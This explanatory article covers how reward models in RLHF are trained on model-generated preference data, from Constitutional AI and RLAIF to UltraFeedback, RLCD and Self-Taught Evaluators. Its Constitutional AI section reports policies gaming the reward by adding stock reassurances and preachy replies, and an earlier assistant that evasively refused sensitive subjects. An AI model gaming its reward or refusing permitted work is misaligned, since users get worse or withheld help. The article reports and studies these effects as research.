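# Reward models trained on model-generated data in reinforcement learning from human feedback

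## What does a reward model do, and where can model-generated data enter it?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of what it writes. The model has already learned to predict the next word across a vast amount of text, but that skill alone does not make its answers useful, true or safe. Although nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer, people can usually look at two answers and pick the better one. A classifier called the reward model learns from these choices to score any response, and the language model then trains to write responses that score well.

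A reward model needs many thousands of comparisons, which are slow and expensive to collect from people. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) puts the price of one comparison at a dollar or more from a person, sometimes above ten dollars, and at less than a cent from a strong language model. Developers therefore use models for much of this work, since models can write the questions and answers and judge which answer is better. Lambert describes AI feedback, in which a language model does the judging, as now a default method.

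### The three steps

RLHF dates from 2017, when researchers trained agents to play Atari games using people's choices between clips of gameplay. Two OpenAI papers later gave it the form that became standard for language models. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) applied it to summaries of Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) extended it to a broad range of instructions and produced InstructGPT. OpenAI used the same method, with slight changes, to train ChatGPT.

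The first step is supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to answer prompts. If a user asks a freshly pretrained model for the capital of France, it may continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", because questions often appear in lists. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to sample prompts, then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The dataset held about 13,000 prompts.

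For each of 33,000 prompts, a labeller then ranked between four and nine responses, all written by models. These rankings were converted into preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same prompt and a label marking the better one. A ranking of four responses yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. The reward model trained on these pairs is itself a language model, but its last layer outputs a single number instead of a choice of next word.

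The third step, reinforcement learning, used 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The language model being trained, called the policy, writes a response, and the reward model scores it. An algorithm then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more probable, and the cycle repeats. During this loop, the labellers' judgement reaches the policy only through the reward model's scores, so even in ordinary RLHF, nearly all the feedback the policy receives comes from a model.

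Both projects worked well for their time. Stiennon and colleagues found that people preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to the Reddit users' own summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger with only supervised training. Labellers also preferred the smallest InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size. Lambert describes newer training methods that run in many rounds, use mostly model-written examples in the supervised step, and add reinforcement learning in which the reward comes from checking an answer, for example in mathematics. Reward models are still used for qualities that can't be checked this way.

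### From comparisons to scores

The standard way to learn scores from choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that every item has a hidden strength and that each choice reflects those strengths with some noise. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The probability that a labeller prefers y₁ to y₂ is then

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

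The function σ turns any number into a probability. This probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten to every score would not change it. The zero point is therefore a convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the Reddit users' summaries averaged zero, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with their contractors' answers.

Training adjusts the reward model so that the labels it saw become as probable as possible. For a pair in which the labeller chose y₁, the loss, meaning the quantity that training reduces, is

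loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)).

Suppose a reward model scores two responses to the question "Why is the sky blue?" at 1.2 and 0.4. The gap is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is 0.69, so the model predicts that a labeller would prefer the first response 69% of the time. If the labeller did choose it, the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. With a plain label, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. Developers commonly train a reward model for a single pass over the data so that it does not fit individual labels too closely.

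A plain label treats a narrow preference and an overwhelming one alike. A soft label keeps the difference by giving the preference as a probability. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, took soft labels from a language model. They showed it two responses, asked which was better, and read off the probabilities that it assigned to "1" and to "2" as its next word. After rescaling to add up to one, these might be 0.6 and 0.4. With q for the probability that the first response is better, and Δ for the score gap, the loss becomes

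loss = −q log σ(Δ) − (1 − q) log σ(−Δ).

When q is 1, this is the plain loss again. For the same two responses and a soft label of 0.6, the loss is 0.6 × 0.37 + 0.4 × 1.17, or 0.69. The gap of 0.8 is now too wide, because it implies a 69% preference and the label is 60%. Training therefore narrows the gap towards 0.41, where σ(Δ) equals 0.6, whereas the plain label would widen it. At 0.41 the loss is still 0.67, because a 60% preference leaves uncertainty that no score can remove.

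People can also produce a label of 0.6, if six labellers on a panel of ten choose the first response. That label measures disagreement among people, whereas the label from Lee and colleagues' method measures how one model's probability is split between two words. Researchers would have to compare the two to find out whether the model's label is a good estimate of the panel's.

The usual test of a reward model is its pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out pairs on which it scores the human-preferred response higher. Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups, trained on data from four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the held-out group and 72.4% on the groups used for training. These figures are close to a natural ceiling, because the labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

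### The penalty for drifting

A policy that chased the score alone could wander off into odd text that happens to score well. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty. For each response y, reinforcement learning maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)].

Here π(y | x) is the probability the policy assigns to the response, π₀(y | x) is the probability the same model assigned to it before reinforcement learning, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, so the term is called the KL penalty.

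For example, if β is 0.1, a response that scores 1.2 and that the policy has made 20 times as probable as it was at the start has a penalty of 0.1 × log 20, about 0.3, which leaves a reward of 0.9. Another response scores 1.4 but has become a thousand times as probable. Its penalty is 0.69, which leaves 0.71, so the lower-scoring response gets the higher reward.

Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy trying varied answers instead of settling on one kind, and it keeps the policy's responses similar to those the reward model was trained on. The second reason matters most for data, because a score is a prediction from past comparisons and becomes less reliable as responses grow less like the ones compared. Overoptimisation is training the policy past the point where a higher score means a better response. The reliability of the scores therefore depends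 on which responses were compared and who wrote them.

### Four slots for a person or a model

Models already write the responses in ordinary RLHF, so the phrase "model-generated data" does not by itself distinguish a newer method from InstructGPT. It helps to specify whether people or models produce each part of the data: the prompts, the responses, the labels and any written reasons for the labels.

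| | Prompts | Responses | Labels | Written reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | People | Models | People | Usually none |
| AI feedback | People or a model | Models | A model | A model, if it explains its choice |
| Labels by construction | People or a model | Models | Nobody compares: the procedure fixes the label | None needed |

InstructGPT's prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions and from the labellers, who had to write instructions at first because few customers had sent any. The summarisation project is a partial exception in the second column because its comparisons included the Reddit users' own summaries as well as samples from several models.

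In that column, "models" can mean the current policy, whose responses are on-policy data, or an older, stronger or unrelated model. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons used responses from the supervised model, the policy's starting point. Lambert considers it important that responses come from the policy or a closely related model, because models have different writing habits, but adds that the need for this is not well documented.

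Labels by construction require no comparison of the responses. In Lambert's example, a developer asks a model for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g, then asks again without that rule. The two poems form a preference pair for the prompt that contains the rule. The first poem counts as better because the model was given the rule when writing it, so nobody has to read either poem to assign the label.

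Written reasons are the part of the data that developers most often leave out. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), people comment on a model's first answer, the model writes several revisions, and the researchers fine-tune it on the revision that best incorporates the comment. That work trains no reward model. In some of Lee and colleagues' set-ups, the labelling model wrote out its thoughts on the two responses before choosing between them. Such reasons can change the label, but the pairwise loss has no term for them, so the reward model learns from the resulting number and not from the reasons themselves.

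### Neighbouring techniques

Several related methods draw on the same kinds of data without training a reward model in the sense used so far.

In direct judging, a language model rates each response during reinforcement learning and its rating serves as the reward, so no reward model is trained on the ratings. Lee and colleagues also used this method, with ratings from 1 to 10. Direct judging is an alternative to a trained reward model and a useful comparison for it.

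Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from preference pairs, as RLHF does, but trains the policy on them directly, without a separate reward model to score new responses. A DPO experiment can still show whether a set of model-labelled pairs is good, since the same pairs could have trained a reward model, but it cannot show how that reward model would score responses unlike those in the set.

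Developers also train content filters on model-written examples of harmful and harmless text, and use them to block requests or answers in a finished product. Such a filter can have the same architecture as a reward model and much the same training data, but it gives no reward unless developers use its output in training the policy. If a developer subtracts the filter's harm score from the policy's reward, the filter becomes part of a reward model, and the quality of its synthetic examples then affects the policy too.

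### What a human label supplies

A person who marks one response as better may be contributing several things, some of which a model may be able to replace more easily than others. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles a labeller can play. These roles have different implications when a system's designers disagree with a labeller about, say, whether a response is harmful.

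In the first role, which Coyne calls extension, labellers apply the designers' judgement to cases that the designers have no time to read, so the designers may overrule a label they dislike. InstructGPT fits this description because its researchers wrote the instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and tended to turn away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

Labellers can also provide evidence. They may know whether a medical claim is true, or what their community finds offensive, which gives designers who disagree a reason to change their minds. Coyne treats an early Anthropic project as an example, because its researchers let labellers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not select them for agreement.

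The remaining role is authority. A random or representative group of people may have some standing to decide how a system should behave, as a small legislature would, whether or not the designers think the group is right. The choice of labellers then becomes a question of legitimacy, which skill at the task alone can't settle.

Real projects mix these roles. Ouyang and colleagues told InstructGPT's labellers to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne objects that a labeller could not tell whether to apply company policy, a personal view or community standards. Ouyang and colleagues called the 73% agreement among their labellers quite high for such a complex task. Coyne thinks agreement is often low across the field and suspects that vague instructions are part of the cause.

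In these roles, a labelling model can contribute in two ways. It can pass on a value judgement, whether the designers' or the public's, when people have written that judgement down. In Constitutional AI, for example, a model applies a list of principles, and Coyne locates the designers' preferences in that list. A model can also use the text it was trained on to supply knowledge of facts and of what people tend to think. It has no comparable claim to authority, because it is not a member of the public whom a fair draw could select.

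A human label also provides a check from outside the system, because people did not acquire their judgement through the training that produced the policy. If a model writes a false sentence that sounds right, a labelling model with similar training may accept it for the same reason that the first model wrote it. People make mistakes too, but less often the same ones. Lee and colleagues note that training a reward model on AI labels amounts to distillation, the copying of one model's behaviour into another, and this can copy errors too. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. Noise tends to average out as the pairs accumulate, but bias does not, because every further label from the same judge is likely to repeat it.

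## How is a reward model trained on another model's labels?

In December 2022, Anthropic published the founding example of AI feedback, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022). The company had earlier paid crowdworkers to judge how harmful responses were, but the workers rewarded evasive answers, so the assistant trained on their labels often refused to discuss sensitive subjects at all. *Constitutional AI* kept human labels for helpfulness but took every harmlessness label from a language model, which applied a list of 16 written principles. The researchers also wanted people to be able to understand the aims of training. The principles fit on a page, whereas nobody can read tens of thousands of separate human choices and say what they add up to.

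### Constitutional AI step by step

The project began with an assistant trained with ordinary RLHF only to be helpful, so it often helped with harmful requests too. The researchers gave it red-team prompts, which are meant to provoke a harmful answer. People wrote 42,496 of these, and a pretrained language model generated another 140,335 after being given some examples.

In a preparatory stage, the assistant answered each prompt, critiqued its answer following a randomly chosen instruction and then revised it, repeating the critique and revision four times. When a user asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, the assistant first recommended an app. In its revision, it called the hacking an invasion of privacy and advised against it. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions and on ordinary helpful answers. The resulting model was the starting point for reinforcement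 learning and also the generator, which writes the responses in the training data.

The labelling then went as follows:

1. The generator wrote two responses to each red-team prompt.
2. The researchers put the conversation and both responses, marked A and B, into a multiple-choice question with one of the 16 principles, drawn at random. One principle asks for the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".
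3. A separate language model, the labeller, received this question after a few worked examples. The question ended with the words "The answer is:".
4. The researchers turned the labeller's probabilities for A and B into a soft label.

Suppose the labeller gives A a probability of 0.30 and B a probability of 0.10, with the rest spread over other words. Rescaling the two probabilities to sum to 1 gives a soft label of 0.75 for A. In the basic version, the labeller was a pretrained model that had not been trained on human preferences.

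This procedure produced 182,831 harmlessness comparisons, one for each red-team prompt. The researchers combined them with 135,296 helpfulness comparisons labelled by people and trained a single reward model on both sets, so AI labels made up about 57% of the data. Reinforcement learning then ran as in ordinary RLHF, with nearly a million additional prompts written by models. Bai and colleagues suspected that using the same model to generate the responses and as the starting policy helped, because the reward model had then been trained on responses similar to the policy's, at least early in training.

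### How strong should a label be?

Bai and colleagues also tried hard labels, which record only the labeller's choice, as 1 or 0. Soft labels gave much better results. The researchers suspected this was because the labeller's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that answers given 70% probability were right about 70% of the time. Such probabilities indicate which comparisons are close.

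Training on a soft label q settles at a score gap of

Δ = log [q / (1 − q)].

With a label of 0.8, the loss is lowest when the reward model's scores for the two responses differ by 1.39, compared with 0.41 for a label of 0.6. With a hard label, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so there is no limit to how far training can push the scores apart.

The researchers also tested having the labeller reason step by step before answering. For this they used the helpful assistant, because it wrote better reasoning than a pretrained model. The reasoning usually ended by naming the better response, so the probability that followed was close to 0 or 1, regardless of how much better that response was. These nominally soft labels therefore acted like hard ones, and policies trained on them gave more extreme responses. Limiting the probabilities to between 20% and 80% helped slightly, and limiting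 them to between 40% and 60%, the range used in the main experiments, helped more.

Clamping caps the score gap. A label of 0.99 corresponds to a gap of 4.6, but clamping reduces the label to 0.6 and the gap to 0.41. In reinforcement learning, the score is weighed against a KL penalty. If the penalty's coefficient β is 0.1, a score advantage of 0.41 offsets the penalty for making a response about 60 times as probable as it was at the start. An advantage of 4.6 offsets the penalty for a factor of about 10²⁰, so the penalty hardly restrains the policy. The drawback of clamping is that nearly every label becomes either 0.4 or 0.6, so the labels no longer distinguish close comparisons from clear ones.

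Spreading the labels across 16 principles made the reward model notably more robust than using one principle for every label. The reward model's input doesn't include the principles, so it learns something like an average of the judgements made under all 16. An odd reading of one principle therefore affects only about a sixteenth of the labels.

### What the crowdworkers preferred

Before relying on AI labels, Bai and colleagues tested whether language models could recognise the better of two responses. They used 438 pairs that Anthropic researchers had written and ranked, 217 of them new and deliberately subtle. Step-by-step reasoning made the larger models much more accurate, and averaging over five samples of reasoning helped a little more. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was nearly as accurate as a reward model trained on several hundred thousand human labels, and the trend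 suggested that larger models would match it. In some of the new pairs, the evasive answer was ranked as worse, which may have lowered the reward model's accuracy because the people who labelled its training data had rewarded evasion.

In the main test, crowdworkers held conversations and, at each turn, chose between responses from two models. The researchers collected 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness, and converted them into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Policies trained with AI feedback were rated more harmless than those trained on human harmlessness labels, both overall and at any given level of helpfulness. They were also almost never evasive. Training on step-by-step labels made the policy slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than training on plain labels.

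Differences in instructions and workers confounded this comparison of human and AI labels. The crowdworkers in the test were told that if two answers were equally harmless, they should prefer one that explained its objections over an evasive one. The workers whose labels had trained the competing policy had no such instruction, and most of them came from different hiring platforms. New human labels collected under the new instruction might have closed some of the gap. The experiment does show that the AI labels were good enough to train on, and that the researchers could change what they rewarded by editing a few sentences instead of collecting a new dataset.

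When trained for too long, the policy became overly harsh towards people who asked harmful questions, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers. One such policy, asked whether white people are superior to other races, firmly rejected the idea and then assured the user at length of their own worth. This is overoptimisation, because the phrases kept raising the reward after they had stopped improving the answers. A likely cause is that many of the principles call for friendly, polite or thoughtful responses, so a warm closing line could raise the score on almost any prompt. Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage preachy or over-reactive responses. The answers seemed to improve, although the researchers judged this by reading samples and did not measure it.

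### Order, reasoning and the size of the labeller

In the multiple-choice format, a language model may favour whichever response comes first or last. Lee and colleagues, whose soft labels the previous section described, measured this position bias and added a correction to their procedure. They used three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 as labellers.

Their prompt had up to four parts: instructions, optional worked examples, the text with its two candidate responses, and an ending such as "Preferred Summary=". For the version with reasoning, they replaced the ending with a request to explain which response was better. They then added the model's explanation and restored the original ending to get the soft label.

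The whole labelling procedure was run twice for each pair, with the responses in opposite orders, and the results were averaged. If the labeller gives a response 0.7 when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes second, its label is 0.6. A labeller that always gives 0.8 to whichever response comes first would give that response 0.8 and then 0.2, which average to 0.5. Averaging therefore turns a preference based only on order into a neutral label, though it can't supply a judgement of which response is better if the labeller never made one.

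To measure the bias, Lee and colleagues counted how often the labeller chose the same position in both orders, which means that it chose a different response each time. They also measured how often the averaged label agreed with a human one. These are their results for summaries of Reddit posts:

| Labeller | Same position chosen in both orders | Position favoured in those cases | Agreement with people |
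|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 Large | 18% | First (94%) | 78.0% |
| PaLM 2 Small | 21% | Second (91%) | 73.8% |
| PaLM 2 Extra-Small | 56% | Second (99%) | 62.7% |

The smallest labeller chose by position more often than by content, which helps to explain why its agreement with people was not far above the 50% expected by chance. The bias also changed direction with model size, so developers cannot correct for it by assuming that every model favours the first response. The 78% agreement rate is close to the 73% to 77% rate at which people agree with one another on this task. This comparison somewhat favours the model, because Lee and colleagues tested the labellers only on pairs where the human labeller was confident.

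A weak labeller could still be useful. When Lee and colleagues trained a policy with labels from the smallest model, people preferred its summaries to those of the supervised model it started from 68% of the time. With labels from the largest model, the figure was 71%, a difference that was not statistically significant. A developer who can afford a larger labeller still has good reason to use one, because the labelling happens only once, before reinforcement learning begins.

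Changes to the prompt had smaller and less predictable effects. On summaries, a bare question gave 76.1% agreement, and asking for reasoning first raised it to 77.5%. Adding detailed instructions, with definitions of qualities such as accuracy and coverage, raised it to 78.0%. Two worked examples raised agreement on harmlessness from 69.4% to 72.1%, but on summaries, with the detailed instructions and no reasoning, eight examples cut it from 77.4% to 69.8%. Sampling 16 explanations and averaging the verdicts also lowered agreement, to as low as 72.8%. Lee and colleagues suggested that the randomness needed to get varied explanations also made them worse.

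Even small gains in agreement may improve the policy. Lee and colleagues trained one policy on labels with 76.1% agreement and another on labels with 78.0%, and people preferred the second policy's summaries 59% of the time. This compares only one pair of policies, so it is weak evidence for a general rule. At 2023 prices, Lee and colleagues estimated that a model's label cost six cents, including the explanation and the second pass in reverse order, compared with 67 cents for a human label.

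### Open datasets labelled by GPT-4

Until 2023, preference data came mostly from companies that could pay for it. Two datasets labelled by OpenAI's GPT-4 then gave researchers outside those companies data to train reward models on. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) collected 63,967 instructions from six public datasets and had four models answer each one, for a total of 255,864 responses.

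The four models were drawn at random from a pool of 17, which included weak and strong members of the same families. If every response in a certain style came from a strong model, a reward model could learn to reward the style and ignore the content. Members of one family tend to write alike but differ in quality, so including them makes style a less useful predictor of quality.

GPT-4 then scored every response from 1 to 5 on four aspects: instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. To make the scores more consistent, Cui and colleagues wrote out what each score meant, asked for a reason with each score, and showed GPT-4 all four responses at once so that it could grade them against each other. Averaging the four scores gives each response a single number, and any two responses with different numbers form a preference pair.

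The reward model trained on these scores alone agreed with people on 66.8% of pairs, averaged over four human-labelled test sets. Adding three human-labelled datasets to the training data raised this to 71.0%, but those datasets came from the same sources as three of the test sets. On the fourth, a set of comparisons called WebGPT that was absent from the training data, accuracy rose only from 65.1% to 65.2%. The added human labels seem mainly to have helped the reward model fit particular datasets. Grading four aspects separately made more difference on WebGPT, where a version trained on one overall score for each response, which GPT-4 had given without seeing the other responses, reached only 62.0%.

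The second dataset, Nectar, uses rankings instead of scores. According to The Decoder's *Starling-7B is a compact but capable LLM trained with AI feedback*, it has 183,000 prompts with seven responses each. Seven ranked responses yield 21 pairs, so the dataset contains about 3.8 million comparisons. Zhu, Frick and colleagues released it with a reward model and a policy trained against that reward model (*Starling-LM-7B-alpha*, 2023). The policy scored 8.09 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of chat ability, up from 7.81 before this training. GPT-4 both labelled the training data and graded the test, so part of the gain may reflect GPT-4's preferences.

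In 2024, *RewardBench* provided a fairer check of the reward model. This benchmark, from the research institute Ai2, tests whether a reward model gives the better of two prepared responses the higher score. Ai2 evaluated more than 30 reward models in the first round, and two from the Starling project were in the top five.

Both datasets had legal restrictions on their use. Zhu and colleagues released their policy model on the condition that nobody used it to compete with OpenAI. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues cite such restrictions on commercial use as a reason to build openly licensed preference data.

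Researchers still use UltraFeedback, often in a simplified version that *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM* (2025) describes. This version takes the highest-scoring of the four responses as the better one and picks the worse one at random from the other three. This gives one pair for each prompt but discards the other two responses and the size of the gap between the pair's scores. The same study compared these pairs with new ones sampled from the current policy. It relabelled the UltraFeedback pairs with the smaller model that had labelled the new ones, so that differences between the labellers would not be mistaken for differences between the responses.

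### Labelling in 2025 and 2026

Developers with a strong model of their own can use it instead of GPT-4 to label data. The Chinese company DeepSeek used its model DeepSeek-V3 to label data for DeepSeek-R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 to judge each pair of responses four times, randomly assigning the responses to positions A and B. They averaged the four judgements and kept only the pairs whose scores differed by more than 1, which left 66,000 pairs for training a reward model for helpfulness. They trained a separate reward model for safety on 106,000 prompts with responses individually labelled "safe" or "unsafe".

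Soft labels and filtering are two ways to handle doubtful pairs. A soft label keeps the pair and trains the reward model to give the two responses similar scores, whereas DeepSeek's filter removes the pair. Filtering excludes labels that the labelling model might have reversed on another try. But it also means that the reward model trains only on clear differences, while a policy late in training may produce responses that differ only slightly.

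Repeated judging also appears to work better with newer models than it did for Lee and colleagues. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the model's score on RewardBench as 87.0 for a single judgement and 89.6 for a majority vote over six. The two tests differ in too many ways to show why. A stronger model's explanations may stay sound when they vary, so that the vote removes random errors without adding new ones.

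Lambert's *Lecture 7* (2026) says that earlier methods of collecting AI feedback read the judge's probabilities for A and B, whereas a modern judge explains its reasoning before selecting a response. Lambert also says that AI data became dependable only with models of GPT-4's class, and that the leading models are now so heavily trained for judging that developers rarely need a specialised judge. Position bias still requires precautions. In *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026), the judge sees every pair in both orders and must choose a winner each time. If the two verdicts conflict, the pair counts as a tie.

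### The work left for people

People still choose the criteria that the labelling model applies. Bai and colleagues wrote their 16 principles in what they called a fairly ad hoc way, and thought a wider group should redo them for real products. Lee and colleagues based their detailed prompt on the instructions that human raters receive. Cui and colleagues wrote the grading standards that GPT-4 applied.

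People also supply examples. In Constitutional AI, the labelling model's prompt included hand-written comparisons before each question, and the model that generated most of the red-team prompts was given human-written prompts as examples. A few examples can influence a very large number of labels, so a poor one does more harm than a single bad label in an ordinary human dataset.

People also choose the labeller, and in Lee and colleagues' results this choice mattered far more than most changes to the prompt. Going from the smallest model to the largest added 15 percentage points of agreement. People choose the settings too, such as the 40–60% clamp or DeepSeek's cut-off for close pairs.

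Finally, the labeller has often been trained on human feedback itself. OpenAI trained GPT-4 partly on people's ratings of its responses, and the labeller that reasoned step by step in Constitutional AI had learned from human judgements of helpfulness. A reward model trained on such a labeller's output therefore learns partly from human preferences, though indirectly, and its developers may not know who those people were or what instructions they were given.

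## Can preference pairs be made so that nobody has to compare them?

A judge that compares two responses makes most of its mistakes when the two are similar, and a weak judge makes many. Labels by construction avoid the comparison. Developers produce one response by a method that should work well and the other by a method that should work badly, and label the first as better, as with Lambert's two goldfish poems. The label can still be wrong, because the bad method sometimes produces the better response. The responses may also differ in other ways, such as length, because of how they were produced, and a reward model can learn those differences instead of quality.

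### One model, two instructions

In *RLCD* (reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation), Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) asked one model for a good answer and a bad answer to the same prompt. They made two copies of the prompt and inserted a short description just before the assistant's reply in each. For harmlessness, one copy described a harmless response and the other a harmful one. The model continued both copies, and the researchers labelled the continuation of the "harmless" copy as better without reading either. They then trained a reward model on the pairs and a policy against that reward model, as in ordinary RLHF.

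The two prompts should differ as much as possible in the quality the developer wants and as little as possible in everything else. If the good prompt were also more formal, its responses might be too, and the reward model could not learn which difference matters. Yang and colleagues advised working harder on matching the wording than on strengthening the contrast. They wrote 16 pairs of descriptions for harmlessness, modelled on the principles of Constitutional AI. They also wrote one pair for helpfulness and three for story outlines.

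In one example, a user wants to call someone an offensive name. Two ordinary samples from LLaMA-7B, Meta's open 7-billion-parameter model, both went along with the request. The same model, acting as judge, still gave one of them a 58% chance of being better. When the model was given contrasting prompts, one response warned that the claim was probably false and could do serious harm, while the other urged the user on.

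Yang and colleagues made one set of pairs with LLaMA-7B and another with the 30-billion-parameter version, using about 40,000 prompts for each task. For comparison, they had the same models label ordinary pairs in the manner of Constitutional AI. The policy was LLaMA-7B every time. People then compared 200 outputs per task on an eight-point scale, which the researchers converted so that the two methods' scores add up to nine and a tie is 4.5 each:

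| Task | Contrast v. AI labels, data from 7B model | Contrast v. AI labels, data from 30B model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 5.62 v. 3.38 | 4.71 v. 4.29 |
| Helpfulness on the harmlessness prompts | 4.64 v. 4.36 | 4.50 v. 4.50 |
| Helpfulness | 5.88 v. 3.12 | 4.51 v. 4.49 |
| Story outlines | 5.97 v. 3.03 | 4.76 v. 4.24 |

The large lead at 7B had almost disappeared at 30B. To find out why, Yang and colleagues kept the contrasted responses but replaced their labels with the judge's. GPT-4 compared policies trained on the two sets of labels. With 7B data, the policy trained on the original labels won 86% of the harmlessness comparisons and 89% of the outline comparisons. With 30B data, it won 55% and 36%. The 7B model could write a bad answer on request more reliably than it could recognise one, whereas the 30B model could do both.

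The contrast may also have become too strong. Yang and colleagues used the same descriptions for both models, and a larger model probably follows them more closely, which makes the pairs easier to tell apart and less informative. They suggested milder descriptions for larger models but did not test them.

The result at 7B is also partly due to a weak baseline. Bai and colleagues had found that a labeller needed worked examples and well over 10 billion parameters to beat chance on harmlessness, and Yang and colleagues' labeller had no worked examples. The reward model trained on its 7B labels agreed with people on only 35.6% of harmlessness pairs, which is below chance. The one trained on contrasted pairs reached 52.4%, barely above chance. On helpfulness, where both methods beat chance, agreement at 7B was 60.6% with the labeller's pairs and 64.4% with contrasted pairs. At 30B, it was 66.2%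 and 66.7%.

### Clear pairs and close pairs

A simple model of the trade-off helps explain these results. Suppose the gap in quality between two responses follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and contrasting prompts move the average gap from 0 to 1 in favour of the good prompt. The bad prompt still produces the better response whenever the gap falls below zero, which is one standard deviation below the average, so 16% of the labels are wrong.

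Now take two responses to the same ordinary prompt, so that the average gap is 0, and a judge who perceives the gap plus some noise, also with a spread of 1. The judge errs when the noise points the opposite way from the gap and is larger. The noise points the opposite way half the time, and in half of those cases it is larger, so 25% of the labels are wrong. For other noise levels, the share of wrong labels is

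(1/π) × arctan(spread of the noise / spread of the gap).

The contrasted pairs have cleaner labels, but fewer of them are close. Close pairs matter because a policy's responses to one prompt tend to resemble each other, and reinforcement learning depends on ranking those responses correctly. If "close" means a gap of less than 0.5 in either direction, the model gives these results:

| How the pair arises | Wrong labels | Share of pairs that are close | Correct labels among close pairs |
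|---|---|---|---|
| Contrasting prompts, average gap 1 | 16% | 24% | 62% |
| Contrasting prompts, average gap 2 | 2% | 6% | 73% |
| Same prompt, judge's noise 1 | 25% | 38% | 60% |
| Same prompt, judge's noise 0.5 | 15% | 38% | 68% |

Of 1,000 pairs labelled by the noisier judge, about 380 are close, and among these the correct labels outnumber the wrong ones by 73. With contrasting prompts and an average gap of 1, about 240 are close and the surplus of correct labels among them is 58. The judge's data therefore contain slightly more information about close cases, despite having more wrong labels overall. Doubling the contrast removes nearly all the errors but leaves only 6% of the pairs close. Halving the judge's noise raises its surplus to nearly 140 and brings its overall error rate below that of the contrasted pairs, which fits the narrowing that Yang and colleagues saw at 30B.

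Real labels were noisier than the model assumes. Yang and colleagues checked theirs against a reward model trained on human preferences, itself an imperfect standard. The reward model agreed with 54% to 74% of the contrasted labels and 44% to 66% of the judge's labels, depending on the task and the size of the generator.

One way to keep the responses in a contrasted pair similar is to make the second by editing the first. In *RMBoost*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2024) had a model write one response, then chose whether the second should be better or worse. They gave the model its first response, this choice and a list of aspects such as relevance and completeness, and it wrote the second response accordingly. For example, it might rewrite a summary to cover less and contain mistakes. The researchers could also use a judge to check the finished pair and discard it if the label looked wrong.

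Shen and colleagues describe the choice of method as a balance between wrong labels and unusual text. Two ordinary samples resemble what the policy will write, but a judge may mislabel them. RLCD alters both responses, whereas RMBoost alters only the second. To measure the alteration, they used the ratio

β = P(second response | prompt, first response, editing instruction) / P(second response | prompt),

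leaving out terms for the label that cancel. A ratio near 1 means that the model could easily have written the edited response without the instruction. The median for RMBoost was closer to 1 than the median for RLCD.

The effect on accuracy was modest. Shen and colleagues trained four small reward models on each of three datasets. With synthetic pairs alone, RMBoost did better than RLCD in seven of the twelve cases and worse in four. With the original labelled pairs added, it did better in eleven, mostly by about a point or less, and tied in the other. The list of aspects seems to matter more than the judge's check. On a question-answering dataset, one reward model's accuracy fell from 68.0% to 63.7% when the instruction asked only for a good or bad response, and to 67.4% without the judge's check.

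The worse answer in a pair can also be a good answer to a different question. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) had a model answer a user's instruction, write a related but different instruction, and answer that one as well as it could. The second answer then served as the worse answer to the original instruction. If the user asks how to get red wine out of a wool carpet, for example, the second answer might explain how to get it out of a cotton shirt. Both answers are well written, so writing quality is less of a clue to which one is labelled worse. Asking the model directly for a bad answer worked less well. After one round of training, the resulting judge scored 80.7 on RewardBench, compared with 83.8 for the judge trained using altered instructions.

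Wang and colleagues trained a judge that writes out its reasons, though the same pairs could train a reward model that outputs a score. For each of about 20,000 instructions, the current judge compared the two answers up to 15 times. The researchers kept one explanation whose verdict matched the label set when the pair was made, and dropped the pair if none did. This filter removes some mislabelled pairs, but also some that are correctly labelled and too hard for the judge. They then trained a new judge on the explanations they had kept and repeated the cycle.

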